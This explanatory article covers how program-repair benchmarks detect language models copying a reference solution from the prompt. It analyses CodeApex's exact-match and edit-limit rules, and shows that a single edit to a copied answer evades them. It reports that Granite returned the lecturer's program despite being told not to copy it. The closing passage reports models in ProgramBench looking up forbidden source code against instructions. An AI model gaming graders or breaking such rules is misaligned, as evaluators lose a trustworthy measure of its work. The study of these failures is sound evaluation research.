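# How program-repair benchmarks for language models guard against copying a correct solution shown in the prompt

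## Program repair tests and the correct answer in the prompt

Automated program repair, which predates today's language models, uses software to correct faults in other software. Early systems such as GenProg searched through variants of a program until one passed its tests. Later ones, as *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026) recounts, filled in repair templates or solved logical constraints. A language model works more directly, reading the faulty program and the rest of the prompt as text and then writing a corrected program.

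Each item in a program-repair benchmark has a problem statement, a faulty program that fails at least one test, and a test suite, which lists inputs and the correct output for each. The model writes a new version of the program, the benchmark's software runs it on the inputs, and the item counts as solved if its outputs match the listed ones. *VIBEPASS* (2026) has a repair task of almost exactly this form, in which the model receives a specification and a buggy solution and must produce a solution that passes all the official tests.

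A small Python function makes a convenient example. It should add up a list of whole numbers:

```python
def total(xs):
    s = 0
    for i in range(1, len(xs)):
        s += xs[i]
    return s
```

Python numbers list elements from 0, but this loop starts at 1, so the function skips the first element. Given `[5, 2, 3]`, it returns 5 instead of 10. It happens to return the correct results for `[0, 4]` and an empty list, which are 4 and 0. If the suite contained only those last two inputs, the faulty function would pass.

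This is the oldest worry about judging repairs by tests. Researchers call a patch "plausible" if it passes the available suite and "correct" if it does what the program should do on every legitimate input. Suppose someone patches `total` by replacing `s = 0` with `s = xs[0]`. The new version adds up any non-empty list properly but crashes on an empty one, so it passes unless the suite tests an empty list. In *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) audited 33 studies of how researchers validate patches, and they treat plausibility as only acceptance by one particular suite. Even that acceptance can be unreliable. In one early setup they describe, the program under repair was the PHP interpreter, and the patched interpreter was used to help judge its own tests.

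Scores differ mainly in how they treat partial success and repeated tries. *VIBEPASS* counts a partial fix as a failure. *CodeApex* (Fu, Chai and colleagues, 2023), a Chinese and English programming benchmark from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, reports the share of items on which the output passes at least one test, the share on which it passes all of them, and the average fraction of tests passed. A program that passes six tests out of ten scores 0.6 on the last measure and 0 on the second. *Benchmarking Educational Program Repair* (Koutcheme, Dainese and colleagues, 2024) lets the model try up to ten times and computes pass@k, the chance that k tries picked at random from those include at least one that passes every test. If two tries out of ten succeed, pass@1 is 0.2 and pass@5 is about 0.78.

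All of these numbers come from test results, though in their correction task Fu and colleagues also give a zero to some outputs that pass, such as those that differ too much from the faulty program. The conventional score has no such conditions and doesn't take the faulty program into account. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) writes it as a function F(C), which equals 1 if the program C passes every test in the suite and 0 otherwise.

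### Repair and regeneration

Where tests alone decide the score, a model can therefore get full marks by regeneration, which means ignoring the faulty program and solving the problem afresh. A repair changes the faulty program so that it passes the tests, but keeps the parts that were correct. F(C) is 1 in both cases. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* criticizes scoring by tests alone for this reason, and adds that hard-coded outputs get the same reward.

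Even a repair that works can change too much of the original program. In teaching, the discussion is about the student's own attempt. Koutcheme and colleagues therefore want a repair to stay close to the incorrect program, just as a good hint stays close to what the student already knows. They acknowledge their assumption that closeness makes the feedback easier to understand. Outside the classroom, the reasons for keeping changes small are more practical. Stoica, Rebedea and Mihaescu (2026), in *Large Language Models for Programming*, point to code review, where a colleague has to read every changed line, and to legacy systems, where a large rewrite brings new risks and breaks established conventions.

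Models also have an incentive to regenerate a program instead of repairing it, because they are often more likely to pass the tests that way. Stoica and colleagues collected about 3,000 submissions from seven users of Codeforces, a site for programming contests, and paired faulty submissions with the same user's later fix. They then gave OpenAI models each problem both with the faulty submission, asking them to change as few lines as possible, and without any submission. On pairs where the user's fix was 80 to 90% similar to the faulty version, line by line, GPT-5.1 solved 98% of the items from scratch and 86% when it had to fix the submission. Where the user's fix was smaller, the model did slightly better by fixing the submission (95%) than from scratch (93%). The researchers acknowledge that some of the advantage of starting from scratch may come from memory, since Codeforces problems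 are common in training data.

To distinguish repair from regeneration, a benchmark needs to measure how much the model changed the code. The classical measure in this field is edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, which Vladimir Levenshtein introduced in 1965. NIST's dictionary entry *Levenshtein distance* defines it as the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that change one string into another. Counted in characters, changing `i<n` into `i<=n` takes one insertion, so the distance is 1. Changing `i<=n` into `j<n` takes a substitution and a deletion, so the distance is 2.

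Edit distance takes little computation, but it doesn't measure how much an edit changes a program's behavior. That single inserted `=` can make a loop run one step too far. Renaming a variable throughout a long program may take dozens of edits and leave its behavior unchanged.

### Why a prompt would contain a correct program

Benchmarks generally include a reference solution, which is a correct program for the same problem. Often only the graders see it. Defects4J, a widely used collection of real bugs from Java projects, works this way. *BRIEF* (2026), which tests a repair method on 835 of those bugs, describes each one as coming with tests that trigger the fault and with the developers' patch, which researchers can compare with candidate patches.

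Some tests include the reference solution in the prompt. This can be realistic even though it seems to give away the answer, because a correct program is already available in some ordinary situations.

Teaching is the clearest case where a repair tool could have a correct solution available. Whoever sets a programming exercise usually has a working solution, if only because an automatic marker needs expected outputs and running a working program is an easy way to get them. Fu and colleagues took their exercises from a university's internal marking system, which had template code for its basic exercises that passes all the tests. Courses that run every year also accumulate correct submissions from earlier students, and Koutcheme and colleagues note that educational repair tools have often used these to build repairs. A tutoring system would have little reason to ignore these solutions when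 helping a student.

Learners who are stuck on an exercise also often look up the official answer on the programming platform, but it sometimes follows a different algorithm from their own. Dai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use a learner in this situation as their illustration in *Learner-Tailored Program Repair*.

In Fu and colleagues' correction task, one of the three prompts contains the problem description, the type of error, a student's faulty program and what they call "standard code", followed by an instruction to output only the corrected code. They explain that engineers can refer to existing code when they correct a program. The other two prompts omit the standard code.

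The engineering reason is weaker than it sounds. Engineers usually consult a neighboring function or an older version, which resembles the code they need but isn't a finished solution. An engineer who found a complete, correct program for the same task would often just use it, and nobody would object. The teaching reason is stronger because the student's own program has a value that a correct program from elsewhere can't replace.

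### What the tests record when the model copies

Two reference solutions for `total` bring out the difficulty. Reference A is the author's program with the loop put right:

```python
def total(xs):
    s = 0
    for i in range(len(xs)):
        s += xs[i]
    return s
```

Reference B uses a function that Python already provides:

```python
def total(xs):
    return sum(xs)
```

Both references are correct. Suppose that the prompt contains the faulty program and reference B, and that the model returns B. The output passes every test, so tests alone give it F(C) = 1 and the maximum average of tests passed. If the model returns B in all ten attempts, pass@k is 1 for every k. But B replaces the author's whole program, including the loop and the running sum, so the model doesn't have to find the starting value that caused the fault. A student who wanted to know why the sums came out short would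 learn only that Python has a `sum` function.

A model that copies the correct program from the prompt would get the same score if someone deleted the faulty program or replaced it with another faulty one. Copying takes less ability than regenerating the solution, because the model only has to recognize which of the two programs is labeled "correct" and doesn't have to be able to solve the problem.

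Adding more tests, the standard fix for weak grading, does not help here. Extra tests catch the version of `total` that crashes on an empty list because that version is wrong. B is correct, so it will pass any valid test. The problem is where the program came from, and a test can't detect that because it only runs the program.

Stricter methods of judging correctness also fail to detect copying. Wu and colleagues describe differential testing, in which graders run the candidate and the reference on the same inputs and investigate any disagreement. A candidate copied from the reference will never disagree with it. A match is good evidence that the model found a correct repair if only the graders have the reference, but if the reference is in the prompt, the model may only have copied it. Wu and colleagues therefore list whether reference code was visible during repair among the facts that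 an evaluation should record.

Discarding any output that matches the reference works well when the prompt contains B, because nobody trying to fix the author's loop would arrive at `return sum(xs)`. When the prompt contains A, the same rule can discard a repair that the model worked out for itself. A programmer who has found the fault needs to change only one line, and the usual Python fix is to delete the starting value, so that `range(1, len(xs))` becomes `range(len(xs))`, which gives exactly reference A. (Changing the 1 to a 0 also works, and differs from A only in writing out the zero.) *Precise Debugging Benchmark* defines a minimal correction as a smallest set of line edits that makes the program pass its tests. No repair can change fewer than one line, so A is a minimal correction of `total` and as good a repair as any.

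A model can therefore submit identical text whether it traced the loop, identified the skipped element and removed the cause, or never used the faulty program at all.

The same coincidence occurs outside toy programs. Wu and colleagues cite a study of 177 patches judged correct, of which 45 differed syntactically from the developers' patch and 132, about three quarters, did not. That proportion may overstate how often honest repairs match a reference, since a patch identical to the developers' is the easiest kind to accept as correct. The developers were also repairing the same faulty program, like the author of A, rather than writing a new solution, like the author of B. Still, when a fault is small and the reference is a repaired version of the faulty program, an honest repair will quite often match the reference exactly. A benchmark such as CodeApex, which marks any output identical to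 the standard code as wrong, will then reject the repair of the programmer who deleted the starting value as well as the output of a model that copied.

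## CodeApex's rule against copied answers and the scores it produced

CodeApex checks for copying only in its correction task, where the model repairs students' C++ programs. A working program is disqualified if it exactly matches the standard code, and it can also be disqualified for exceeding the task's edit limit. The two rules overlap, so the effect of the copy check depends on how much the standard code differs from the faulty program.

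### The faulty programs and the prompts

The task has 1,330 faulty programs for 116 exercises. Students had submitted them to the marking system, which recorded why each one failed. 1,175 programs gave a wrong answer, 69 ran for too long, and 86 had a runtime error, such as division by zero.

Fu and colleagues wanted faults that a programmer could correct in a limited number of steps. They looked for students who had submitted both an incorrect and a correct program for the same exercise, and kept a pair only if the two programs were within an edit distance of 50. The incorrect program became the test item, so every item has at least one repair within 50 edits, the student's own. Fu and colleagues don't state the unit, but they cite Levenshtein's paper, so they presumably counted characters. Fifty characters is about two lines of C++ the length of `if (n == 0) return 0;`.

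The simplest of the three prompts contains the exercise and the faulty program. The next adds the type of error, and the last also adds the standard code. Each includes an instruction to correct the existing code so that it passes the tests. In Fu and colleagues' printed examples, none of the prompts mentions the 50-edit limit, and the one with the standard code has no instruction against returning it.

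The printed example is an exercise that asks whether a character is a letter. The student's program declares a variable called `aa`, checks whether it lies between a and z or between A and Z, and prints "yes" or "no". It never reads the input. Adding `cin>>aa;`, which reads a character into the variable, would repair it with eight characters. The standard code for this item contains the same check as the student's program, down to the variable name and the unusual spacing inside the brackets. (It seems to have lost a line in the illustration, since it never reads the input either.)

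The resemblance matters because Fu and colleagues don't explain where the standard code comes from. The example looks more like the student's own corrected program than the marking system's template code, which is the obvious candidate. If the prompts generally contained the student's corrected program, every reference was within 50 edits of the faulty program, because Fu and colleagues selected the pairs that way. If they contained one template per exercise, the template would be close to some students' programs and nothing like others.

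### The scores and the two rules

CodeApex calls its three measures AC@1, AC@all and AC Rate, and uses them for its code generation task as well. Let N be the number of faulty programs, t the number of tests for a given program, and p the number of those tests that the model's output passes. Adding up over all N programs gives:

```
AC@1    = (1/N) × Σ (1 if p ≥ 1, otherwise 0)
AC@all  = (1/N) × Σ (1 if p = t, otherwise 0)
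AC Rate = (1/N) × Σ (p / t)
```

Suppose four outputs are each run on ten tests and pass 10, 10, 6 and 0 of them. AC@1 is then 0.75, AC@all is 0.5 and AC Rate is 0.65. AC Rate is never lower than AC@all or higher than AC@1, because an output that passes every test counts as 1 in all three scores, while one that passes only some tests counts as 0 in AC@all, a fraction in AC Rate and 1 in AC@1.

Two rules can override the test results. The edit limit is meant to prevent models from regenerating the program instead of repairing it. Whichever prompt the model received, an output more than 50 edits away from the faulty program is invalid and scores 0, even if it passes every test. The exact-match rule rejects outputs identical to the standard code, and it applies only when the prompt contains that code.

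### How the rules interact

The edit limit voids any model output whose edit distance from the faulty program is more than 50. It therefore already voids a verbatim copy of the reference solution if the reference is more than 50 edits from the faulty program. The exact-match rule can change a score only if the reference is within 50 edits of the faulty program.

The edit limit would void a copy of only one of the two reference solutions for `total`. The faulty function has 88 characters, counting spaces and line breaks, and reference B, which returns `sum(xs)`, has 33. Each edit changes the length by at most one character, so turning the faulty function into B takes at least 55 edits. The edit limit would therefore void a copy of B even without the exact-match rule. Reference A differs from the faulty function by three deleted characters, so only the exact-match rule would reject a copy of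 it.

So the edit limit already handles cases where the reference is very different from the buggy program. The exact-match rule matters only when the two are close, which is when a match is the weakest evidence of copying. The problem is worse if the standard code was the student's own correction, because the rule would then forbid the only answer known to satisfy the edit limit.

Some close references do not create this problem. The limit is a fixed number of characters, whatever the program's length, and two C++ programs for a short exercise may share their opening lines, their `main` function and their closing `return 0;`. A reference could therefore use a different method and still be 45 edits away. A real repair would be unlikely to match that reference, so the exact-match rule would mostly catch copied answers.

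Near-copies are a separate matter, since the exact-match rule ignores them. Edit distance obeys the triangle inequality: going from one text to another by way of a third never takes fewer edits than going directly. Applied to the three programs, this gives

```
d(f, r) − d(r, o)  ≤  d(f, o)  ≤  d(f, r) + d(r, o)
```

Suppose that the model copies the reference but makes three edits, for example by renaming the variable `s` in reference A to `t`, which changes three characters. The output is then at most three edits closer to the faulty program than the reference is, and at most three edits further away. What happens to it depends on the reference:

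| Distance from faulty program to reference | Verbatim copy | Copy with three edits |
|---|---|---|
| 47 or less | Rejected by the exact-match rule only | Passes both rules |
| 48 to 50 | Rejected by the exact-match rule only | Depends on the edits |
| 51 to 53 | Void under the edit limit | Depends on the edits |
| 54 or more | Void under the edit limit | Void under the edit limit |

The copy of A with a renamed variable is at most six edits from the faulty function, so it would get full marks. A single edit to a copied reference avoids the exact-match rule, and if the reference is within 49 edits of the faulty program, the edited copy is also within the edit limit.

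By the same inequality, the edit limit somewhat restricts copying when the reference is far from the faulty program. If the reference is 80 edits away, any valid output must differ from it by at least 30 edits. A model could still meet that requirement by taking the reference's loop and keeping the student's variable names and layout. It is hard to tell from the text alone whether the result is a repair or a disguised copy.

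### Spaces and line breaks

In C++, most spaces and line breaks have no effect on what a program does, so a scoring script can normalize whitespace, removing it or putting it in a standard form, before comparing two programs. Fu and colleagues don't mention whether theirs does. The README they published with their data doesn't show this either, because it covers only the benchmark's other two tasks, multiple-choice questions and code generation. In November 2025, both the README and the website where they invite other researchers to submit results still listed code correction as a future addition.

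The missing detail affects both which copies the check misses and which real repairs it rejects. Without normalization, a model can pass by copying the standard code and adding one space or a blank line at the end. Normalization would catch that copy, but it would also reject more real repairs. In the example about letters, one programmer might add `cin>>aa;` and another `cin >> aa;`. If the standard code has the first form, a raw-text comparison rejects only the first programmer's repair, while a comparison that ignores spaces rejects both.

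The edit limit is just as sensitive to whitespace. Many models tidy the layout of the code they return, and indenting 13 lines by four more spaces takes 52 edits, which would void a correct repair without normalization. Ignoring whitespace also brings some distant references within the limit. Turning the faulty `total` into reference B takes at least 55 edits when spaces and line breaks count, but at most 40 when they don't. The edit limit would then no longer void a copy of B, and only the exact-match rule could.

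### The scores

These results are old. CodeApex first appeared in September 2023, and the version of the paper with the correction task cites work from January 2024. GPT-4 was the strongest model tested, and there doesn't appear to be a published rerun with current models. The table compares AC@all for the prompt with only the error type and the prompt that adds the standard code. Fu and colleagues ran each prompt in Chinese and in English.

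| Model | Chinese, error type | Chinese, standard code | English, error type | English, standard code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.677 | 0.594 | 0.632 | 0.475 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.548 | 0.332 | 0.346 | 0.259 |
| WizardCoder-15B | 0.412 | 0.243 | 0.232 | 0.139 |
| StarCoder | 0.377 | 0.303 | 0.311 | 0.278 |
| Baichuan-Chat-13B | 0.256 | 0.208 | 0.055 | 0.180 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 0.238 | 0.280 | 0.161 | 0.208 |
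| ChatGLM2-6B | 0.089 | 0.165 | 0.080 | 0.211 |
| InternLM-Chat-7B | 0.066 | 0.134 | 0.061 | 0.244 |
| ChatGLM-6B | 0.051 | 0.157 | 0.003 | 0.111 |
| BELLE-LLaMA-13B-2M | 0.017 | 0.040 | 0.058 | 0.147 |
| BELLE-7B-1M | 0.006 | 0.050 | 0.001 | 0.101 |

Models that were already good at the task did worse when the prompt included a correct program (the standard code), and weak models did better. In Chinese, the five models that scored above 0.25 with the error type all scored lower with the standard code, and the other six all scored higher. The English results split the same way, except that Baichuan started out weak there and improved. GPT-4 solved 900 of the 1,330 items in Chinese with the error type and 790 with the standard code. In English, it solved 841 with the error type and 632 with the standard code.

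GPT-4's headline correction score of 66% can't come from the prompt with the standard code, because all its scores with that prompt were lower. The exact-match rule therefore didn't affect the 66% figure.

Fu and colleagues comment only on the gains. They write that the standard code enabled models that couldn't do the task to correct code, by giving them a template whose structure and logic they could follow. That may be right. ChatGLM-6B wrote fully correct programs for only about 9% of the exercises in the Chinese generation task, so it probably took much of what it needed from the standard code. But a model that copied the standard code and changed one space would produce the same gain without identifying the student's error.

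With the standard code in the prompt, outputs that passed any tests usually passed all of them, which fits either account. In Chinese, with the error type alone, 44% of ChatGLM3-6B's outputs passed at least one test and 24% passed every test. With the standard code, the figures were 29% and 28%. Partial successes almost disappeared, as one would expect if the outputs that still worked stayed close to the standard code, which was already correct.

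Some of the English gains also depend heavily on the choice of baseline. ChatGLM-6B scored 0.058 in English with the simplest prompt, and adding the error type lowered this to 0.003. Its score with the standard code was almost forty times the error-type score but only roughly double the simplest-prompt score. Baichuan's score rose only slightly over the simplest prompt, from 0.174 to 0.180.

### Why the stronger models fell

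The most obvious explanation is that the stronger models copied the standard code and the exact-match rule marked those answers wrong. The printed prompt contains no warning against copying. Some of the rejected outputs could also have been real repairs that happened to match the standard code.

The edit limit could cause the same drop even if no output exactly matched the standard code. The limit applies to the other prompts too, but a model that has seen the standard code may borrow its structure, rename variables to match it, or copy it with small changes. If the standard code differs greatly from the faulty program, these outputs exceed the limit and don't count, even though they pass the tests.

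The extra program, though correct, may also have led the models to produce more outputs that failed the tests. The English results show that a small change to the prompt could greatly lower these models' scores. GPT-3.5-turbo solved 655 items with the simplest prompt, 460 when the prompt also gave the type of error, and 345 when the standard code was added as well. Giving the type of error therefore lowered its score more than the standard code and the exact-match rule did together. In Chinese, giving the type of error made almost no difference.

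Chance is a poor explanation for GPT-4's loss of 110 items in Chinese and 209 in English. Fu and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7, which makes the model's output partly random, so a second run would give somewhat different results. But if the model wrote one output per item, the difference between two runs of the same prompt would have a standard deviation of at most about 26 items.

The results by type of error give only weak evidence about why scores fell when the prompt included the standard code. Runtime errors often have a small, local cause, such as an index beyond the end of an array, so a real repair is more likely to match a nearby reference. In Chinese, GPT-3.5-turbo solved 64 of the 86 programs with runtime errors when it had the error type, but only 30 when it also had the standard code. GPT-4 went from 72 to 66. It should have lost far more if the exact-match rule had been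 rejecting most real repairs of such errors. Copying by GPT-3.5-turbo would fit these numbers better, but so would distraction.

Fu and colleagues did not publish the three counts that would settle the question: how many outputs were identical to the standard code, how many exceeded the edit limit, and how many failed the tests. They also withheld the benchmark's standard answers to keep the test fair, so outsiders can't easily reconstruct the counts.

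### Scores that contradict their definitions

The published results have some minor discrepancies. The paper's conclusion gives the number of faulty programs as 1,332, and the text refers to correction results for seven models although the tables list eleven. A more serious discrepancy concerns AC Rate, which by definition can't be lower than AC@all.

With the prompt that includes the standard code, AC Rate is lower than AC@all for nine of the eleven models in Chinese and for all eleven in English. In Chinese, for example, GPT-4 has an AC Rate of 0.527 and an AC@all of 0.594. With the other two prompts, AC Rate is lower in only 9 of 44 cases, eight of which involve GPT-3.5-turbo or GPT-4. It is never lower in the overall results for code generation, where there is no faulty program and neither rule applies.

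Part of the reason seems to be that Fu and colleagues calculated AC Rate differently from their formula. The published rates for the 69 programs that ran too slowly all match, within rounding, a whole number of tests out of 493. For instance, 0.0913 is 45 out of 493, and 0.3854 is 190 out of 493. Dividing all the tests passed by all the tests run produces such numbers, whereas the formula averages the fraction of tests passed for each program. Pooling the tests gives more weight to programs with more tests, so the rate can fall below AC@all. It can also rise above AC@1, as it does for WizardCoder, whose rate on the slow programs in Chinese with the simplest prompt is 0.507, although only 42% of its outputs passed any test.

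Pooling can't explain all the scores, however. With the standard code in Chinese, ChatGLM-6B passed every test on 18 of the 69 slow programs. Fu and colleagues report five to ten tests per exercise, so those 18 outputs must have passed at least 90 tests in total, but the published rate corresponds to 45 passed tests.

Some exercises may have far fewer than five tests. The generation results give this some support, because on exercises that wrap the task in a story, most models have identical values for AC@1, AC@all and AC Rate, as they would if each of those exercises had a single test.

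Alternatively, the scoring script may have set void outputs to zero when calculating AC Rate but not AC@all. That would explain why the contradictions are concentrated in the prompt with the standard code, where both rules apply. The scores in the table above would then include copies of the standard code at full marks, and neither the exact-match rule nor the edit limit could have caused the drop in GPT-4's score.

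## What models do when told not to copy the reference

None of the prompts Fu and colleagues printed tells the model not to return the standard code. That instruction is easy to add, and if models reliably obeyed it, a benchmark would hardly need a copy check. Orvalho, Janota and Manquinho (2025) gave this instruction to six small open models in *Counterexample Guided Program Repair Using Zero-Shot Learning and MaxSAT-based Fault Localization*. One of them, IBM's Granite, returned the reference solution in half of its successful repairs.

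The 1,431 faulty programs came from an introductory C course, and each compiled but failed at least one test. Besides Granite, the models were Google's CodeGemma and Gemma, Meta's CodeLlama and Llama3, and Microsoft's Phi3. Phi3 has 3.8 billion parameters and the others have 7 or 8 billion. Orvalho and colleagues wanted models that a university could run on its own hardware without sending students' work to a company, so they compressed each one to fit on a 16-gigabyte graphics card. They allowed 90 seconds per program.

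In their basic prompt, the researchers ask the model to fix all the bugs and add, "Modify the code as little as possible." The exercise, the tests, the lecturer's program and the student's program follow. The heading above the lecturer's program includes the words "Do not copy this program". The researchers hoped that models would reuse correct snippets from that program without returning the program itself, but the prompt doesn't define how much reuse counts as copying.

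### The largest of three numbers

One exercise asks for a program that reads three whole numbers and prints the largest. A student's attempt stores them in `f`, `s` and `t` and then works through a chain of conditions:

```c
if (f < s && f >= t)       printf("%d", f);
else if (s > f && s >= t)  printf("%d", s);
else if (t < f && t < s)   printf("%d", t);
```

Only the middle of the three conditions is correct. For the input (6, 2, 1), the first two conditions are false and the last is true, so the program prints 1. For (1, 2, 3), no condition is true, so the program prints nothing. It passes the remaining test, (−1, 3, 1), because the middle condition handles that input.

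The lecturer's program has no such chain. It puts the larger of the first two numbers in a variable `m`, and then replaces `m` with the third number if that is larger:

```c
m = m1 > m2 ? m1 : m2;
m = m3 > m ? m3 : m;
```

Nobody correcting the student's conditions would end up with these two lines, so a match here is good evidence of copying, unlike a match with reference A for `total`. Given only the exercise and the tests, neither Granite nor CodeGemma could repair the student's program in 90 seconds, even with repeated tries. When the prompt also included the lecturer's program, both models returned that program despite being told not to copy it.

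### Replacing the faulty lines with holes

Orvalho and colleagues address this by finding the faulty lines before the model starts. Their tool CFaults gives each statement in the student's program a switch that can suspend it, and translates the program and all the failing tests into one logical formula. A MaxSAT solver, which satisfies as many parts of a formula as it can, then finds the smallest set of statements that, if suspended, would let every failing test pass. In the example, those are the first and last conditions. Changing only the first could never make the program print 3 for the input 1, 2, 3, and changing only the last could never make it print 6 for 6, 2, 1.

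The next step replaces each faulty statement with a numbered hole. The researchers call the result a program sketch. The model then has to complete the sketch, which suits language models because they are good at filling in missing text. For comparison, the researchers also tried a milder version that keeps the faulty lines and marks them with a `FIXME` comment.

The software then runs the completed program on the tests. If the program fails, the model receives one of the failing inputs with the correct output and tries again, until it succeeds or time runs out. *MENTOR* (2026), the journal extension of this work, reports that 89% of successful repairs came on the first attempt and that the average was 1.14 attempts. It credits the feedback with a significant improvement, but its counts hardly support that. When given sketches and no reference, three models made 2 to 13 more repairs with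 the feedback than without it, and the other three made 10 to 12 fewer.

Granite and CodeGemma both repaired the student's program at the first attempt when given a sketch of it. Granite changed the first condition to `f >= s && f >= t` and replaced the last with a plain `else`. The `else` works because the program reaches it only when the third number is the largest.

### How the researchers discounted copies

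Orvalho and colleagues still count a copied reference as a repair, since it passes the tests. To account for copying, they report results separately for prompts with and without a reference, and add a second measure, the distance score.

This score uses tree edit distance, abbreviated TED. A compiler reads a program as a tree, in which each operation is a node and the things it operates on hang below it. TED is the edit distance between two programs' trees, counted in nodes instead of characters. For each successful repair, the score is

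```
max(0, 1 − TED(output, faulty program) / TED(reference, faulty program))
```

If the reference is 40 tree edits from the student's program, a repair that takes 4 edits scores 0.9 and a copy of the reference scores 0. A model that regenerates the program and changes it by 40 edits or more also scores 0. So does a repair that happens to match the reference, even if the model didn't copy it. For example, the best repair of `total` matches reference A. A low score therefore shows that the model changed the program about as much as copying would have, but doesn't prove that it copied.

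Orvalho and colleagues publish the sum of the distance scores over all the programs a model repaired. This sum can rise just because the model repaired more programs, so the table below shows the sum divided by the number of repairs. Each cell gives the number of programs repaired, out of 1,431, with this average in brackets. All four prompts included the exercise, the tests and the feedback.

| Model | Faulty program, no reference | Faulty program, reference | Sketch, no reference | Sketch, reference |
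|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite | 624 (0.81) | 828 (0.35) | 681 (0.78) | 876 (0.38) |
| CodeGemma | 606 (0.80) | 576 (0.76) | 688 (0.77) | 739 (0.67) |
| Llama3 | 590 (0.62) | 691 (0.55) | 591 (0.65) | 730 (0.58) |
| CodeLlama | 500 (0.88) | 525 (0.77) | 561 (0.83) | 675 (0.68) |
| Gemma | 492 (0.60) | 607 (0.38) | 534 (0.64) | 732 (0.43) |
| Phi3 | 489 (0.60) | 444 (0.33) | 535 (0.60) | 647 (0.39) |

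Showing models the reference usually raised the number of repairs, but it lowered every model's average score, with or without sketches. It also lowered the sum of the scores for five of the six models. The sum for the sixth, Llama3, rose from 384.5 to 423.0 with sketches, so at least some of its extra repairs kept a good part of the student's program.

CodeGemma and Phi3 repaired fewer programs when the prompt included the reference alongside the full faulty program. No copy check or edit limit applied to these counts, so neither can explain the drop. The reference may have distracted the models, or the longer prompt may have used up more of their 90 seconds.

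### Granite's copies

Orvalho and colleagues report the number of copies for only one model and prompt. Of the 876 programs that Granite repaired with the sketch and the reference, 442 had a tree edit distance of zero from the reference. Some could be independent repairs that happened to match it, but probably not many, because Granite's scores were much higher without the reference.

The copies add nothing to the total score, so the other 434 repairs account for all of it and average 0.77. Granite averaged 0.78 without the reference. It seems to have either returned the lecturer's program outright or made a repair about as small as it would have made anyway.

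Without the reference, Granite repaired 681 programs from sketches. With the reference in view, it either copied the reference or failed to repair the program in at least 247 of those cases. The number of programs passing the tests rose from 681 to 876, but a benchmark that rejected the copies would have recorded a fall from 681 to 434. GPT-4's scores on CodeApex fell in the same way. Granite's results show that copying alone can produce such a fall, but it is still unknown whether it did so for GPT-4.

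Orvalho and colleagues write that the models often simply copied the reference, which is a fair description of Granite but too broad for all six. A copy scores 0 and no repair can score more than 1, so the number of copies can't exceed the number of repairs minus the sum of their scores. With a prompt in *MENTOR* that supplies the reference but neither the exercise nor the tests, CodeGemma repaired 445 programs with a total score of 373.5, so it copied at most 71 times, or 16% of its repairs. Its copy in the example of the three numbers was therefore not typical. With the same prompt, Granite repaired 775 programs with a total score of only 93.8, an average of 0.12.

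The researchers report no run without the instruction, so it is unclear how much it helped. Granite might have copied even more often without it. A model that always returned the lecturer's program would presumably have passed the tests on all 1,431 items, and no model came close to that. The instruction may be part of the reason, along with the request for small changes and the time limit.

### What the sketches did to copying

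When the prompt had no reference, every model repaired more programs from a sketch than from the full faulty program, although Llama3 repaired only one more. When the prompt included the reference, sketches also raised the number of repairs but did little to reduce copying. The average score rose by 0.03 to 0.06 for four models and fell by about 0.09 for CodeGemma and CodeLlama. Granite's 442 copies all came from a prompt that contained a sketch.

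A model can copy the lecturer's reference program because the software only runs the finished program on the tests. The model is supposed to fill the holes in the sketch and leave the other lines alone, but it can ignore the sketch and return the lecturer's program, which passes. Orvalho and colleagues could have rejected any output that changed a line outside the holes. They did not, so only the prompts without a reference prevented this kind of copying.

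*MENTOR* also reports results with the lecturer's program replaced by the most similar correct program from another student. Granite then generally made smaller changes, but this doesn't mean it copied less, since copying a similar program is also a small change. The distance scores don't help here because they seem to use inconsistent baselines. Sketches raised the sum of the scores for every model when the prompt had no reference or the lecturer's, but lowered it for every model when the prompt had the similar student program (from 453.4 to 172.3 for Granite). The most likely explanation is that some of these sums measure distance from the lecturer's program and others from the student's.

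Copying also affects *MENTOR*'s headline repair rate of 64.4%, which Granite reached with the lecturer's program in the prompt. Two older tools that don't use language models repaired 34.6% and 6.3%. One of the two prompts that reached 64.4% had an average distance score of 0.38, about the same as the prompt that produced the 442 copies. Without a reference, the best rate for a single model and prompt was 48.3%, still higher than the older tools' rates, even though those tools had correct programs to work from.

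### Newer models

There appears to be no published test in which a model from 2025 or 2026 is shown a reference solution and told not to copy it. Granite's behavior is that of a compressed model with 8 billion parameters, and current models may behave differently. Some recent studies test related instructions, but none puts a reference in the prompt.

Newer models edit less when asked to preserve the original code. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, put one or two small faults into each of 400 short Python functions and asked frontier models to fix them, first without and then with a clause asking them to keep as much of the original code as possible. They measured excess editing, which is how much more of the function the model changed than the smallest fix required, as a share of the function's length. The clause reduced the average from 0.195 to 0.131, leaving about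 two thirds of the excess, and lowered it in all 50 combinations of model and settings. For GPT-5.5 at its high reasoning setting, it fell from 0.299 to 0.159. The models also passed the tests slightly more often with the clause.

*Precise Debugging Benchmark* compared similar prompts with and without a request for minimal edits on 500 programs, and measured the share of a model's edits that were needed. Gemini 2.5 Pro's share was 40 percentage points lower without the request. GPT-5.1-Codex's share was below 20% without the request, and reached only 40% with it on the full benchmark.

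Some recent prompts contain outright bans. In one prompt, *PreciseCoder* (2026) gives the model a faulty program with a candidate fix and forbids it to generate a new solution from the problem description. But it also tells the model to return the candidate unchanged if it is already correct and minimal, so copying is sometimes the right answer.

An instruction not to copy can also seem useless when there is little copying to prevent. *On the Possibility of Breaking Copyleft Licenses When Reusing Code* (2025) compared ChatGPT's Java output with existing public code and found about the same similarity whether or not the prompt asked for original work. The study concludes that such a request doesn't work, but the similarity scores were close to zero in both cases, so they could hardly have been lower. Any copied code would also have come from the model's training, not its prompt.

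*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) has the closest test of how newer models respond to a ban on copying, though it isn't a repair task. The model gets a working compiled program and its documentation, and has to write source code that behaves the same way. In one experiment, the researchers gave four models internet access but told them that cheating, including looking up the original source code, was not allowed. Nine automated reviewers, three instances each of GPT 5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then read the record of each attempt, and a violation counted only if a majority found it. They flagged Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 36% of tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 on 21%, Gemini 3 Flash on 20% and GPT 5 mini on 1%. Most of the violations were source code lookups.

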